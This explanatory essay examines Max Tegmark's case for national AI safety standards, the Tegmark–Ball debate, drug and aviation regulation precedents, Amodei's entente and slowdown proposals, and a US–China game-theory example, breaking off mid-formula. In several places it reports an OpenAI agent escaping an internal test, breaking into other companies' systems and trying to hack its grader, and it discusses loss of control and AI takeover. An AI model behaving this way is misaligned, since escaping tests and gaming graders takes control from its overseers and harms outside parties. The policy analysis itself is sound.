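# Max Tegmark's case for national AI safety standards before an international agreement

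## Tegmark's argument, step by step

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where his research group has worked on AI safety since 2017. He is also president of the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. The institute works on biotechnology and nuclear weapons as well as AI. It makes grants, does policy research, grades AI companies on safety and organises public statements. In 2023 it organised an open letter, signed more than 33,000 times, calling on AI laboratories to pause their most advanced work for at least six months.

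In October 2024 Tegmark published *The Hopium Wars*, an essay arguing against a strategy that was gaining support in Washington and among some AI developers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls it the entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would try to get well ahead of China and other rivals in powerful AI, even temporarily, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and blocking its rivals' access to advanced chips. The coalition would use that lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that sided with it, until its adversaries found it better to stop competing.

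Tegmark's answer depends on four terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, a definition he takes from the AI researcher Shane Legg. Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Tegmark uses "tool AI" to mean AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. He counts self-driving cars and today's military AI as tools.

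Commenters immediately objected to the last definition, that of tool AI. One of them, Gordon, asked whether tool AI was really any safer than other AI. Tegmark replied that it was safe by definition, because a system without a quantitative guarantee of control would fail the safety standard and its maker could not release it. The response was that most readers take "tool AI" to mean something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own, whereas Tegmark's definition would include an agent that worked independently as long as somebody could control it. The definition's scope is also unclear. Another commenter asked how to classify o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had just previewed, since it was far from obvious how anyone could give such a guarantee for it or its successors.

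### The six steps

1. AGI is nearer than the means of controlling it. Developers will probably learn to build AGI, Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars*, before anyone learns to keep it in check. The claim is comparative, and he says that the date of AGI does not matter to it. For the first half he points to expert forecasts, which have moved sharply closer. For the second he points to research on alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend), most of which, he thinks, trains models not to say bad things and leaves open what they want. He later added a number. In a debate carried by The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* in late 2025, he said that he and three MIT graduate students had modelled the most popular proposal for controlling superintelligence, recursive scalable oversight, and that it failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Some of the essay's commenters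 answered that plans for control did exist, at least in outline. Tegmark's response was that they came with no quantitative bounds on risk, which society demands of aircraft and reactors. So part of the quarrel is over how much proof is enough.

2. A race to AGI is therefore a suicide race. An ordinary arms race at least rewards whoever wins it. In this one, by Tegmark's account, "both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line". He expects an American sprint to provoke a Chinese one, and expects both sides to cut corners on safety. The "therefore" matters. If a careful leader had a fair chance of keeping control, the race would be a dangerous gamble with a real prize at the end of it. Tegmark notes that Amodei and other supporters of the entente accept that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and part from him only in predicting that they will not lose control.

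3. Countries regulate dangerous products for their own sake, and can regulate AI the same way. Almost every state has safety standards for drugs, aircraft and food, and adopted them "out of national self-interest, not as a favor to other nations". A national safety standard in this sense is a legally binding domestic rule under which a company must show that a product is safe enough before it may sell it or, for the riskiest kinds, develop it. Tegmark puts potentially uncontrollable AGI in the riskiest class, alongside bioengineering that could start a pandemic. He explains the lack of such rules for AI in the United States by the newness of the industry and the slowness of regulators, and sees no national aversion to standards behind it. Critics such as Dean Ball, his opponent in the 2025 debate, doubt that the model carries over to so general a technology.

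4. China's leaders want to stay in charge, and so have their own reason to forbid uncontrollable AI. The essay itself says little about this; Tegmark spelled it out in his replies to readers. It is not in the interest of the Chinese Communist Party, he wrote, "to disempower itself by allowing a Chinese company to build uncontrollable AGI". He told CNBC soon afterwards, in an interview reproduced in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*, that the incentive would hold "even if the U.S. didn't exist". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China was not persuaded. She told CNBC that people had once predicted the Party would hold back the internet for the same reason, wrongly, and that she expected Beijing to try to dominate AGI while limiting what it may do at home. Her forecast presupposes an AGI that stays within the limits set for it, which is what Tegmark denies in step 1. But it does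 bring out a weakness. A government that prizes control has a reason to forbid AGI if it thinks the technology uncontrollable, and a reason to want it badly if it thinks otherwise.

5. Once both powers have standards, they gain by aligning them and by pressing third countries to join. Tegmark gives two motives. Drug and aviation regulators found it useful to compare notes with their foreign peers and to harmonise their rules, partly because this made it easier for domestic firms to win approval abroad. With AI there is also the danger of leakage, since a company could escape the rules by moving to a weaker or more corrupt state. The United States and China would therefore have an incentive to work on "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit".

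6. Meanwhile both countries prosper with tool AI. Tegmark's slogan is "Go full steam ahead with tool AI", for every tool that meets the standards. He expects medicine, cleaner energy, safer roads and cheaper goods from it, and claims that both countries would grow richer by a much greater factor than either could by taking over the other's share of world power. AGI, he says, adds too little beyond this to justify the risk, and another couple of decades would be worth the wait. This is the least developed of the six steps. He lists applications but does not estimate what a country would forgo by stopping short of AGI. He also had to qualify the slogan when a commenter, Tamsin, pointed out that a controllable assistant could help somebody build an uncontrollable one. Reasonable standards, he agreed, would presumably ban fully unrestricted "superassistants" too.

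### Self-interest first, agreement afterwards

Tegmark argues that national self-interest, rather than a good American example, would lead China to abstain from AGI. A commenter named Akash assumed that the plan relied on cooperation, and asked whether Tegmark would support the entente if China were proven unwilling to cooperate. Tegmark replied that it was a mistake to think either country would abstain from AGI only because of a deal between them: "they'd each unilaterally do it out of national self-interest." He told another reader, Nicholas, that the root cause of a good future with AI "won't be international coordination, but national self-interest".

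If he is right, much of the usual difficulty disappears, because neither government has to trust the other or move first in the hope of being copied. The United States would not be restraining its companies in exchange for Chinese restraint, so it would lose nothing by acting before China promises to do the same. An international agreement comes in at the fifth step, when the two governments have already bound their own companies and start to worry about companies in other countries.

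Akash had also asked what the United States should do if China's leaders really were rushing to build AGI. Tegmark did not say. He replied that they would see their own interest once they understood the stakes, and that neither government had yet "fully understood the game theory payout matrix". He blamed what he called a well-funded disinformation campaign like those for tobacco and asbestos. His prediction therefore applies only to governments that believe step 1, and in October 2024 he thought neither government did.

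### How the case changed between 2024 and 2026

At first Tegmark mostly repeated the sequence. At the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024, he predicted that the US and Chinese governments would adopt standards independently, then start talking, and then ask how to keep North Korea from building AGI. Finally, they would push the rest of the world into a moratorium treaty that would last until somebody solved the control problem. According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* (2024), he said that "whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control to this future machine species".

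He added a domestic reason in an interview at the same event, which Pascale Davies of Euronews reported in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*. American companies were racing one another as well as China, he said, and only national standards could stop that. He said the United States should adopt them "not to appease China", and China should likewise act to keep its own companies from causing harm. In the CNBC article of December 2024, he similarly said his "optimistic path forward" was for the two countries to "unilaterally impose national safety standards" to protect themselves.

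Tegmark's argument changed most in the debate with Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A Future of Life Institute statement from October 2025 had prompted the debate. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Tegmark now argued that people who invoke China conflate two races. One is a race for economic, technological and military dominance, which a country wins by building powerful tools that it can control. The other is a race to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody yet knows how to control. He was content for the United States to run the first race but considered the second suicide.

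In his 2024 essay, Tegmark called the outcome he wanted a détente and played down what either country could gain from dominance. He still saw some rivalry, telling one commenter that both sides would forge ahead with "increasingly powerful yet controllable tool AGI" under the existing nuclear stand-off. But by late 2025 he was presenting competition with China as legitimate, even welcome, and he praised the Action Plan for pursuing it without once mentioning superintelligence. This change makes his case easier to present to an audience that wants an American lead. It also makes the case depend more on the distinction between a tool and something more, which his commenters had already found hard to draw.

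In 2024 Tegmark wanted to hold back AGI until its makers could control it, but from late 2025 he spoke mostly of superintelligence. He still used controllability as the test, so the change may be one of emphasis. He put the chance of losing control at over 90% if the United States continued without anything like drug regulation for AI. In the same debate, he described himself as "actually quite optimistic" because he thought neither Beijing nor, in the end, Washington would let that happen.

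At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Tegmark complained that America regulated its AI companies less than its sandwich shops, and asked for binding standards like those every other industry has to meet, according to Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026). He returned to China in an interview with TechCrunch on 27 February, reproduced in PoweredByAI's *The trap Anthropic built for itself* (2026). He said that Xi Jinping would never tolerate a Chinese company building something that could overthrow the Chinese government, and that American security officials would soon see superintelligence as a threat to their own government. The Future of Life Institute had already said something similar in a statement opposing a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, where it called describing AGI as a threat to national security an understatement. In the interview, Tegmark added a Cold War version of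 the two races. He said the United States had beaten the Soviet Union in the race for economic and military dominance without ever entering the other race, over "who could put the most nuclear craters in the other superpower".

He took the analogy further on 29 April 2026, in a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders convened at the Capitol and two researchers joined from Beijing. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) called it a rare cross-border discussion. In the transcript, published in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Tegmark argues that a shared danger gives countries reason to collaborate "even if they don't trust each other at all", as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did. Each superpower refrained from a nuclear first strike because it knew that a strike would be suicidal,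 which resembles step 4. Disarmament had to be negotiated, so it belongs with step 5.

In an interview of 30 July, Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark called for a red line against recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own more capable successor without human help. The essay had allowed for limits on development but had not named this one. OpenAI had by then disclosed that one of its experimental agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into other companies' systems. A rule that applies only at the point of sale would not cover either danger, because both arise inside the laboratory. Tegmark also seemed more confident about China. He said it would be "quite easy to come up with agreements with China" once there was real political will to regulate AI, and he cited an earlier precedent than Reagan's, the nuclear deals that Jimmy Carter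 and Leonid Brezhnev made with very little trust between them.

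## Whether AI can be licensed like medicines and aircraft

The third step in Tegmark's argument was that countries can regulate AI as they already regulate other dangerous products. Under the system he proposes, a company must measure a product's harms and benefits before selling it, and submit the figures to independent experts with no financial stake. If the experts are not convinced that the benefits outweigh the harms, the company has to come back with a better case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles new medicines in roughly this way, and Tegmark often calls his proposal an "FDA for AI".

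Requirements would rise with the potential for harm. In his November 2025 debate with Dean Ball, which The Cognitive Revolution carried in full, Tegmark sketched four classes of AI system, much like the safety levels that some AI companies have adopted voluntarily. Translation software, which might at worst embarrass somebody, would face very light requirements. A system that was good at designing proteins or DNA would face heavier ones, and its maker would have to put numbers on the risk. *The Hopium Wars* gives two such numbers from other industries: a jet engine's failure rate is below one in a million per hour, and a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown is below one in a million per year. (In the debate he put the legal limit for reactors at one in 10,000 per year, which is a hundred times looser.)

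For the riskiest class, the rules would cover development as well as sale. Tegmark models this on gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. They need special laboratories and advance approval. He considers recursive self-improvement the digital equivalent and sees no reason to exempt it from binding rules.

Tegmark would be content to start with a minimal rule requiring a company to make "a good quantitative case" before launch that its system will not overthrow the US government. He thinks everything else could wait for a broader political discussion.

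### Ball's objections

Ball supports some regulation of AI but rejects a general requirement to get permission first. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic harms from AI, but supported its narrower successor, SB 53. Between the two bills, OpenAI released o1, which persuaded him that reasoning models might soon help somebody make a pathogen.

He first argued that a law against superintelligence has to define it, and that any plausible definition would also cover systems that people want. He described a model that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, compresses a century of science into a decade, writes code and reasons about law better than anyone, and speeds up AI research. He expected such a model by about 2030 and did not think it would be especially dangerous. He said that in practice a ban would mean allowing GPT-6 and forbidding GPT-7 because somebody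 had decided GPT-7 was too scary.

Tegmark answered that his standards need no definition of superintelligence. The law would list the outcomes that society will not accept, such as help with bioweapons or the overthrow of the government, and the company would have to show that its system was unlikely to cause them. This avoids the need for a definition, but the regulator still has to decide which systems need a safety case. Tegmark's test was whether plausible experts think a system could cause harm. Some experts would certainly think that Ball's GPT-7 could, so it would reach the market only if its maker could produce the evidence.

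Ball doubted that AI could be licensed like medicines and aircraft. He pointed out that the Federal Aviation Administration asks for positive statements about parts and their makers, such as that a turbine blade has a certain chemistry or that the firm making it has a designated risk officer. It does not ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash, because nobody can prove a negative. Tegmark agreed, but said that the government ultimately cares about the overall failure rate and lets companies choose how to achieve it.

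Suppose an aircraft engine's true failure rate were one in a million per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* hours would be about e^(−n/1,000,000), which drops to 5% only when *n* reaches three million. Testing whole engines for that long is impractical, so engineers also estimate the rate from the known behaviour of the parts. A large AI model has no parts with known failure rates, but ten thousand copies of an AI agent could log three million hours in under a fortnight. Such testing might work well for common faults, but it would work badly for loss of control, because no laboratory can safely give a system a real opportunity to seize power.

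A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* made the point by comparing rating an AI's trustworthiness to giving your uncle an honesty coefficient. Another, Noosphere89, thought that formal proofs of safety were out of reach and unnecessary, but might support requiring developers to estimate that their system had less than a 1% chance of ending the world, which they would achieve by combining imperfect safeguards. Such a requirement may be the most a regulator could ask for at present, and it is far less demanding than the standards for jet engines.

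Ball also argued that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and testing them in a constrained setting. A law that forbids this must either stop the research needed to lift the ban or make an exception for an approved group. Tegmark did not answer this directly. His comparison with biology suggests that he would have governments license the laboratories, as they do for dangerous pathogens, and allow the work in stages, which is the exception Ball was worried about.

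Ball said an approved group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a global government cartel. His nightmare was a society in which a few people control the technology, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has very little power over their own lives. He thought licensing made this outcome substantially more likely, and he feared it more than losing a race to China. Tegmark's closest reply was that unregulated superintelligence would concentrate power too. He said some of those who wanted superintelligence prohibited were afraid of depending on handouts from a handful of people in San Francisco. According to Digital Watch, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, argued at Davos in January 2026 that a few companies already hold most of the data and computing power. So Ball should compare licensing with an industry that is already concentrated. Licensing could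 still make that concentration worse, since large companies can afford a safety case more easily than small ones.

Ball also expected the regulator's remit to grow, because the many established businesses and professions that AI will threaten would use a licensing body to block it, for instance by demanding proof that a model will not eliminate jobs. Tegmark conceded that he could see this "getting very political". He has also widened his own proposals. At Davos he applied the drug model to AI companions sold to 12-year-olds, arguing that a company should first have to run a clinical trial and measure suicidal thoughts. A trial can measure that harm, so it suits the FDA's methods better than loss of control does. The proposal also shows how quickly a regulator could acquire a second task.

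Finally, Ball said that regulators are bad at foreseeing how people will adapt. They tend to picture AI as a meteor about to hit a society that stands still. Someone shown the AI tools of 2025 in 2020 would have predicted ruined elections and no more software engineers. Rules based on such guesses are hard to change. For example, the FDA still tests drugs for their average effect on large groups, although many diseases need personalized treatment. Ball would let courts deal with harms as they appear and turn the lessons into standards over a decade or more.

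Tegmark agreed that this approach had worked for fire and cars, and said it could keep working for most AI. He argued that it fails when even one mistake is unacceptable, which is why nobody is allowed to buy a hydrogen bomb and pay for the damage later. Ball partly agreed, accepting that such risks call for more than liability because no company could pay if its model helped someone start a pandemic that cost $100 trillion. He preferred to guard the physical bottlenecks, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening could stop a person from using AI to make a virus, but it would do little about a system that has escaped its maker's control and does not need a virus.

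Shapira, the host of *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, suggested that the real disagreement was over what would happen if governments did little more than they already had. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made up the figure on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of AI at over 90%. This gap explains much of their disagreement, but not all of it. Ball said he would not support a law under which the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but that such a law would not worry him. It would be close to Tegmark's minimal rule, which Ball opposed because he did not believe it would stay minimal.

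### The Statement on Superintelligence

Tegmark says that the law need not mention superintelligence, which is odd because his institute had just asked for a prohibition on it. The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and the statement had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month. The prohibition would last until both scientists and the public were satisfied. Its supporters described it in different ways. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, as saying that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The press release also quotes Tegmark as saying that experts want to ban superintelligence.

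Tegmark said the vagueness was deliberate. In an exchange with Ball before the debate, he argued that people agreed child labour should be illegal before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and that this agreement gave experts a reason to work out the details. Ball replied that child labour was far easier to define and police. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The condition "until proven safe" bothered him because he could not see how the research would proceed.

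In the short run, the Statement and the licensing scheme would have much the same result. Tegmark thinks that nobody could make a safety case for superintelligence today, so a regulator that required one would effectively prohibit it. The two differ on whether public support is necessary. A drug company does not need public support once the FDA is satisfied, whereas the Statement would keep superintelligence illegal if the public did not want it, even if every expert considered it safe. The comparison with medicines does not support this requirement, which is a political choice about what kind of future to have.

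In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Tegmark's claim that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence" seems to count everyone outside that 5%, so the 64% figure is the better measure of support for the Statement.

### What happened with thalidomide

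Tegmark's favourite example in the debate was thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea. He wrongly said that it caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the worldwide total at somewhat more than 10,000 babies. Very few of them were American, because the FDA had not approved the drug. The agency first allowed a company to market thalidomide in 1998, for a complication of leprosy.

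Thalidomide harmed some Americans. While its application was pending, the manufacturer, Richardson-Merrell, gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in what the company called clinical trials. Tantibanchachai reports that at least 207 of the patients were pregnant. Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* reports that the FDA's figure in August 1962 was 624. The FDA officially counted 17 injured babies, about half of them harmed by tablets obtained abroad. That count was too low. The author Jennifer Vanderbes has found about 100 living survivors, and many other babies were stillborn or died young.

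The actual history of thalidomide supports Tegmark's case better than his own version does. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who reviewed the application, asked the company for more evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Because the company had to show that it was safe, Kelsey did not have to predict what it would do to a baby's limbs. The company could not show this, so the drug stayed off the American market while dozens of other countries sold it. Tegmark wants an AI regulator to work the same way. About half of the injuries the FDA counted came from the American trials, which the law barely regulated. New rules soon required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before trying a drug on anyone, which supports his view that some products need regulating before they go on sale.

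The history of drug regulation also gives Ball's view some support. Congress gave the FDA its power to check the safety of new drugs in 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people, and strengthened the law in 1962 because of thalidomide. Both times the standards followed the harm, as Ball says they usually do. The stricter standards also reduced the number of new drugs. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 a year before the 1962 law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it. Some of the missing drugs were probably useless, since companies now had to prove that a drug worked, but it is unlikely that all of them were.

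A drug trial also limits harm in a way that an AI trial may not. Tegmark suggested that the right way to test thalidomide would have been to give it to a small number of mothers first, which would have confined the harm to those exposed to the drug. An AI system that escaped during a test could harm people outside it.

### Whether "tool AI" assumes what it has to show

One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* objected that defining tool AI as AI that people can control assumes what is in dispute. Control is easy to show for AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins. For a general assistant that manages somebody's daily affairs, nobody knows what level of risk to expect, and this returns to the old argument about whether AI is controllable.

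Tegmark did not reply to this comment, but his answer to Gordon, that the company would have to provide the guarantee of control, also covers it. He told Gordon that there are already rules on who may use tools that are controllable but still dangerous, such as plastic explosives. Gordon was not satisfied. He thought "tool AI" was just a new name for what others call safe or aligned AI, with too little detail for anyone to act on.

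Tegmark's definition of tool AI is circular, but this is harmless in a legal category, as it is with "approved medicine". It becomes a problem when he uses the definition to forecast that tool AI will deliver almost everything people want from AI. The forecast is true only if the useful systems turn out to be controllable, which is what his critics want him to show.

Today's general-purpose agents, which write software, use other programs and work for long periods without supervision, are hard to classify. Tegmark does not regard them as AGI; by a measure he helped to devise, GPT-5 was 57% of the way there. But he counts a system as a tool only if it can be controlled, and the OpenAI agent that escaped from its internal test plainly failed that requirement. If he applied the guarantee strictly, the leading agents would probably fail, and the AI industry would lose its main product until somebody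 worked out how to provide the guarantee. If he accepted a measured rate of accidents instead, many agents could stay on sale, but the standard would be much weaker than the one he describes for reactors. He has not said which he would choose. The choice matters because, under the strict version, a country that adopted his standards would give up far more than superintelligence.

### Medicines and aviation took different routes

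Tegmark also uses other industries as examples to support his fifth step, in which countries write their own rules first and harmonise them later. Medicines fit this pattern well. The United States required evidence of safety from 1938, and European countries built up their own systems in the 1960s, after thalidomide. In 1990, regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan set up the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for testing. Each regulator still makes its own decision about each drug. Countries could start regulating without a treaty, but harmonisation was slow. The ICH came 52 years after the American law, and China's regulator joined only in 2017.

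Aviation, by contrast, had international rules early, because planes cross borders and a country has to care about the condition of foreign aircraft overhead. A convention signed in Paris in 1919 dealt with certificates of airworthiness, seven years before the United States had a federal law on air safety. In 1944, 52 states signed the Chicago Convention, which created what is now the International Civil Aviation Organization and provided for common minimum standards. Governments still inspect and certify their own aircraft, and other members must accept the certificates if the standards behind them meet the minimum.

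Even so, the history of aviation partly supports Tegmark's case. The Soviet Union stayed out of the Chicago system until 1970, but the United States made its own planes safe without waiting for it, and American passengers benefited regardless of what Moscow did. Americans also benefited when Kelsey, at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide while it was on sale in West Germany. In both cases a national standard protected people at home because most of the danger from a bad product fell on those who used it. If Tegmark is right about uncontrollable AI, it would be different, because a country that had banned it could still lose everything to a system built elsewhere.

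## Whether a country should hold back without knowing what its rival will do

Because of this danger from abroad, some of Tegmark's critics think democracies have to secure a lead over China before they can safely slow down. Others want the United States and China to hold back together, with a way to check on each other. Tegmark thinks each country should hold back without waiting for the other.

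### Amodei's case for a lead

Dario Amodei set out the entente strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He compared the coalition's offer to share the benefits of AI to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Each country that accepted would leave the remaining adversaries more isolated. He ended the passage, which *The Hopium Wars* quotes at length, by hoping for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

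This view rests on the belief that somebody will build powerful AI whatever the democracies do. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that the leading political systems will shape the rules and norms for AI. It adds that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, hack foreign governments and companies, and strengthen its army. A government with much better AI could do all this more thoroughly, and perhaps permanently.

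Noosphere89, a commenter on Tegmark's essay, thought the real disagreement was over which disaster was more likely. He gave Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 5–25%, and guessed that Amodei put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody intervened. Someone with those estimates could take loss of control seriously and still want to race.

Tegmark replied that without a convincing plan for controlling AGI, building it would be crazy even for someone who feared dictatorship far more than extinction. That is a good answer to someone who thinks control is very unlikely, but Amodei does not think that.

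### The call to slow down in September 2026

In January 2026 Amodei was still arguing, in an essay summarised by Semafor, that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. On 12 September he called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the escape of OpenAI's agents, which had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because studying the dangers of the models of that time would have been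 like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

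Other laboratory heads quickly supported Amodei. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserves the companies' current order would benefit the leader. This is a good argument for having governments set the pace, though it does not make Amodei's fears less reasonable.

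Amodei had changed his mind about speed much more than about China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". In June, Bessent had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On this view, democracies could slow down only as much as their lead allowed. Otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them and run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. If those projects kept control of their AI, they could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

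Bauschard agreed that the United States could not simply stop, but thought Amodei had left too much out. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals and energy to build drones. Amodei also warned that AI might escape human control, but his argument about China assumed it would obey whichever state had built it. And a large American lead might frighten Beijing into attacking Taiwan, or sabotaging American AI projects, before the lead became permanent. That risk is a serious problem for the entente, which relies on adversaries accepting a bargain once they have fallen far enough behind.

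In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. But Amodei now proposed legislation with mandatory testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under this limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, including those used only inside a company. These rules have a lot in common with Tegmark's national standards, though Amodei would keep the export controls on chips and try to stay ahead of China. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, he said in December that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted it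 would last.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does not think the American lead is long enough for this plan. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. By his group's modelling, the proposed waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland and Tegmark both want America to act before there is a deal, but only Lifland says what it should do if China races anyway.

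### The demand for assurance

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. If American laboratories slow down while China continues at full speed, the United States may lose a strategic advantage. If China restrains its developers but suspects that American laboratories are secretly advancing, it has every reason to defect.

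She does not think this requires the two governments to trust each other, or to agree on anything except catastrophe. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or getting better at manipulating its tests. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, the governments would slow or stop specified kinds of development. Perfect verification is impossible, so they would aim to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that both sides complied. The Toda Peace Institute also wants verification that works between rivals, but would have an international body with wider legitimacy than a coalition of democracies certify the most dangerous systems.

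The terms of a deal matter too. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. This is a problem for Amodei, who wants both China's cooperation and a lasting American lead.

Two years before Wagman, readers of *The Hopium Wars* had made much the same objection. The commenter who thought "tool AI" assumed what was in dispute wrote that some leaders would risk uncontrollable AGI if the alternative was the other side taking over. The commenter added that a government could impose safety standards on consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI for its army. In this commenter's view, Tegmark's argument could work if both sides trusted each other to apply the standards universally, which takes international cooperation, or if everyone already knew that AGI was very likely to be uncontrollable, which was the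 point under debate.

Nathan, another commenter, thought defection would get easier every year. Even if all large training runs stopped, he expected better hardware and algorithms to bring self-improving AGI within reach of small data centres, then home servers, and finally ordinary computers, all within about ten years. Governments would have to inspect one another's secret military sites and eventually confiscate personal computers, and he did not believe they would. His objection applies to Wagman's pact as much as to Tegmark's standards, and it is especially strong against Tegmark's suggestion that humanity could wait another couple of decades for AGI.

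Tegmark answered that the leaders had misread the payoffs. He told Noosphere89 that he had yet to hear a version of the "but China!" argument that made sense to someone who believed the race was suicidal. An exchange between two other readers illustrates his point. One said that the United States and China would pause if and only if each could confirm that the other had paused too. The other asked why they would need confirmation if both believed that building the technology would kill them.

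But a leader who believes that AGI is very dangerous may still want one in a laboratory, to learn how dangerous it is before an enemy has one. One commenter thought that warnings would make such a leader spend more on the race, unless they also convinced the leader that the system would escape from the laboratory. The OpenAI incident makes such an escape easier to believe in than it was in 2024.

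### A worked example

The following numbers are only an illustration. Two countries each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 1. If one country builds AGI first and can control it, that country gets 1.5 and its rival gets 0.3. If the first AGI escapes control, both get 0. Two racers are equally likely to finish first, and a lone racer always does. The chance that the first AGI escapes control is *p*.

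A lone racer can then expect 1.5(1 − *p*), and the country that held back can expect 0.3(1 − *p*). If both race, each can expect 0.9(1 − *p*), because 0.9 is halfway between 1.5 and 0.3.

| Chance of escape (*p*) | Both hold back | You race alone | Rival races alone | Both race | Hold back if the rival's chance of racing is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.72 | never |
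| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 | about 45% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.09 | about 93% |

At *p* = 0.2, racing is better whatever the rival does. A country that races gets 1.20 instead of 1 if the rival holds back, and 0.72 instead of 0.24 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 0.72, although each would get 1 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise from the rival to hold back does not solve it, because a country that believes the promise still does better by racing.

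When *p* rises above 1/3, a lone racer can expect less than 1, and the game becomes an assurance game. Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races. If *q* is the chance that the rival will race, holding back is better when

(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q*(1 − *p*) > 1.5(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) + 0.9*q*(1 − *p*).

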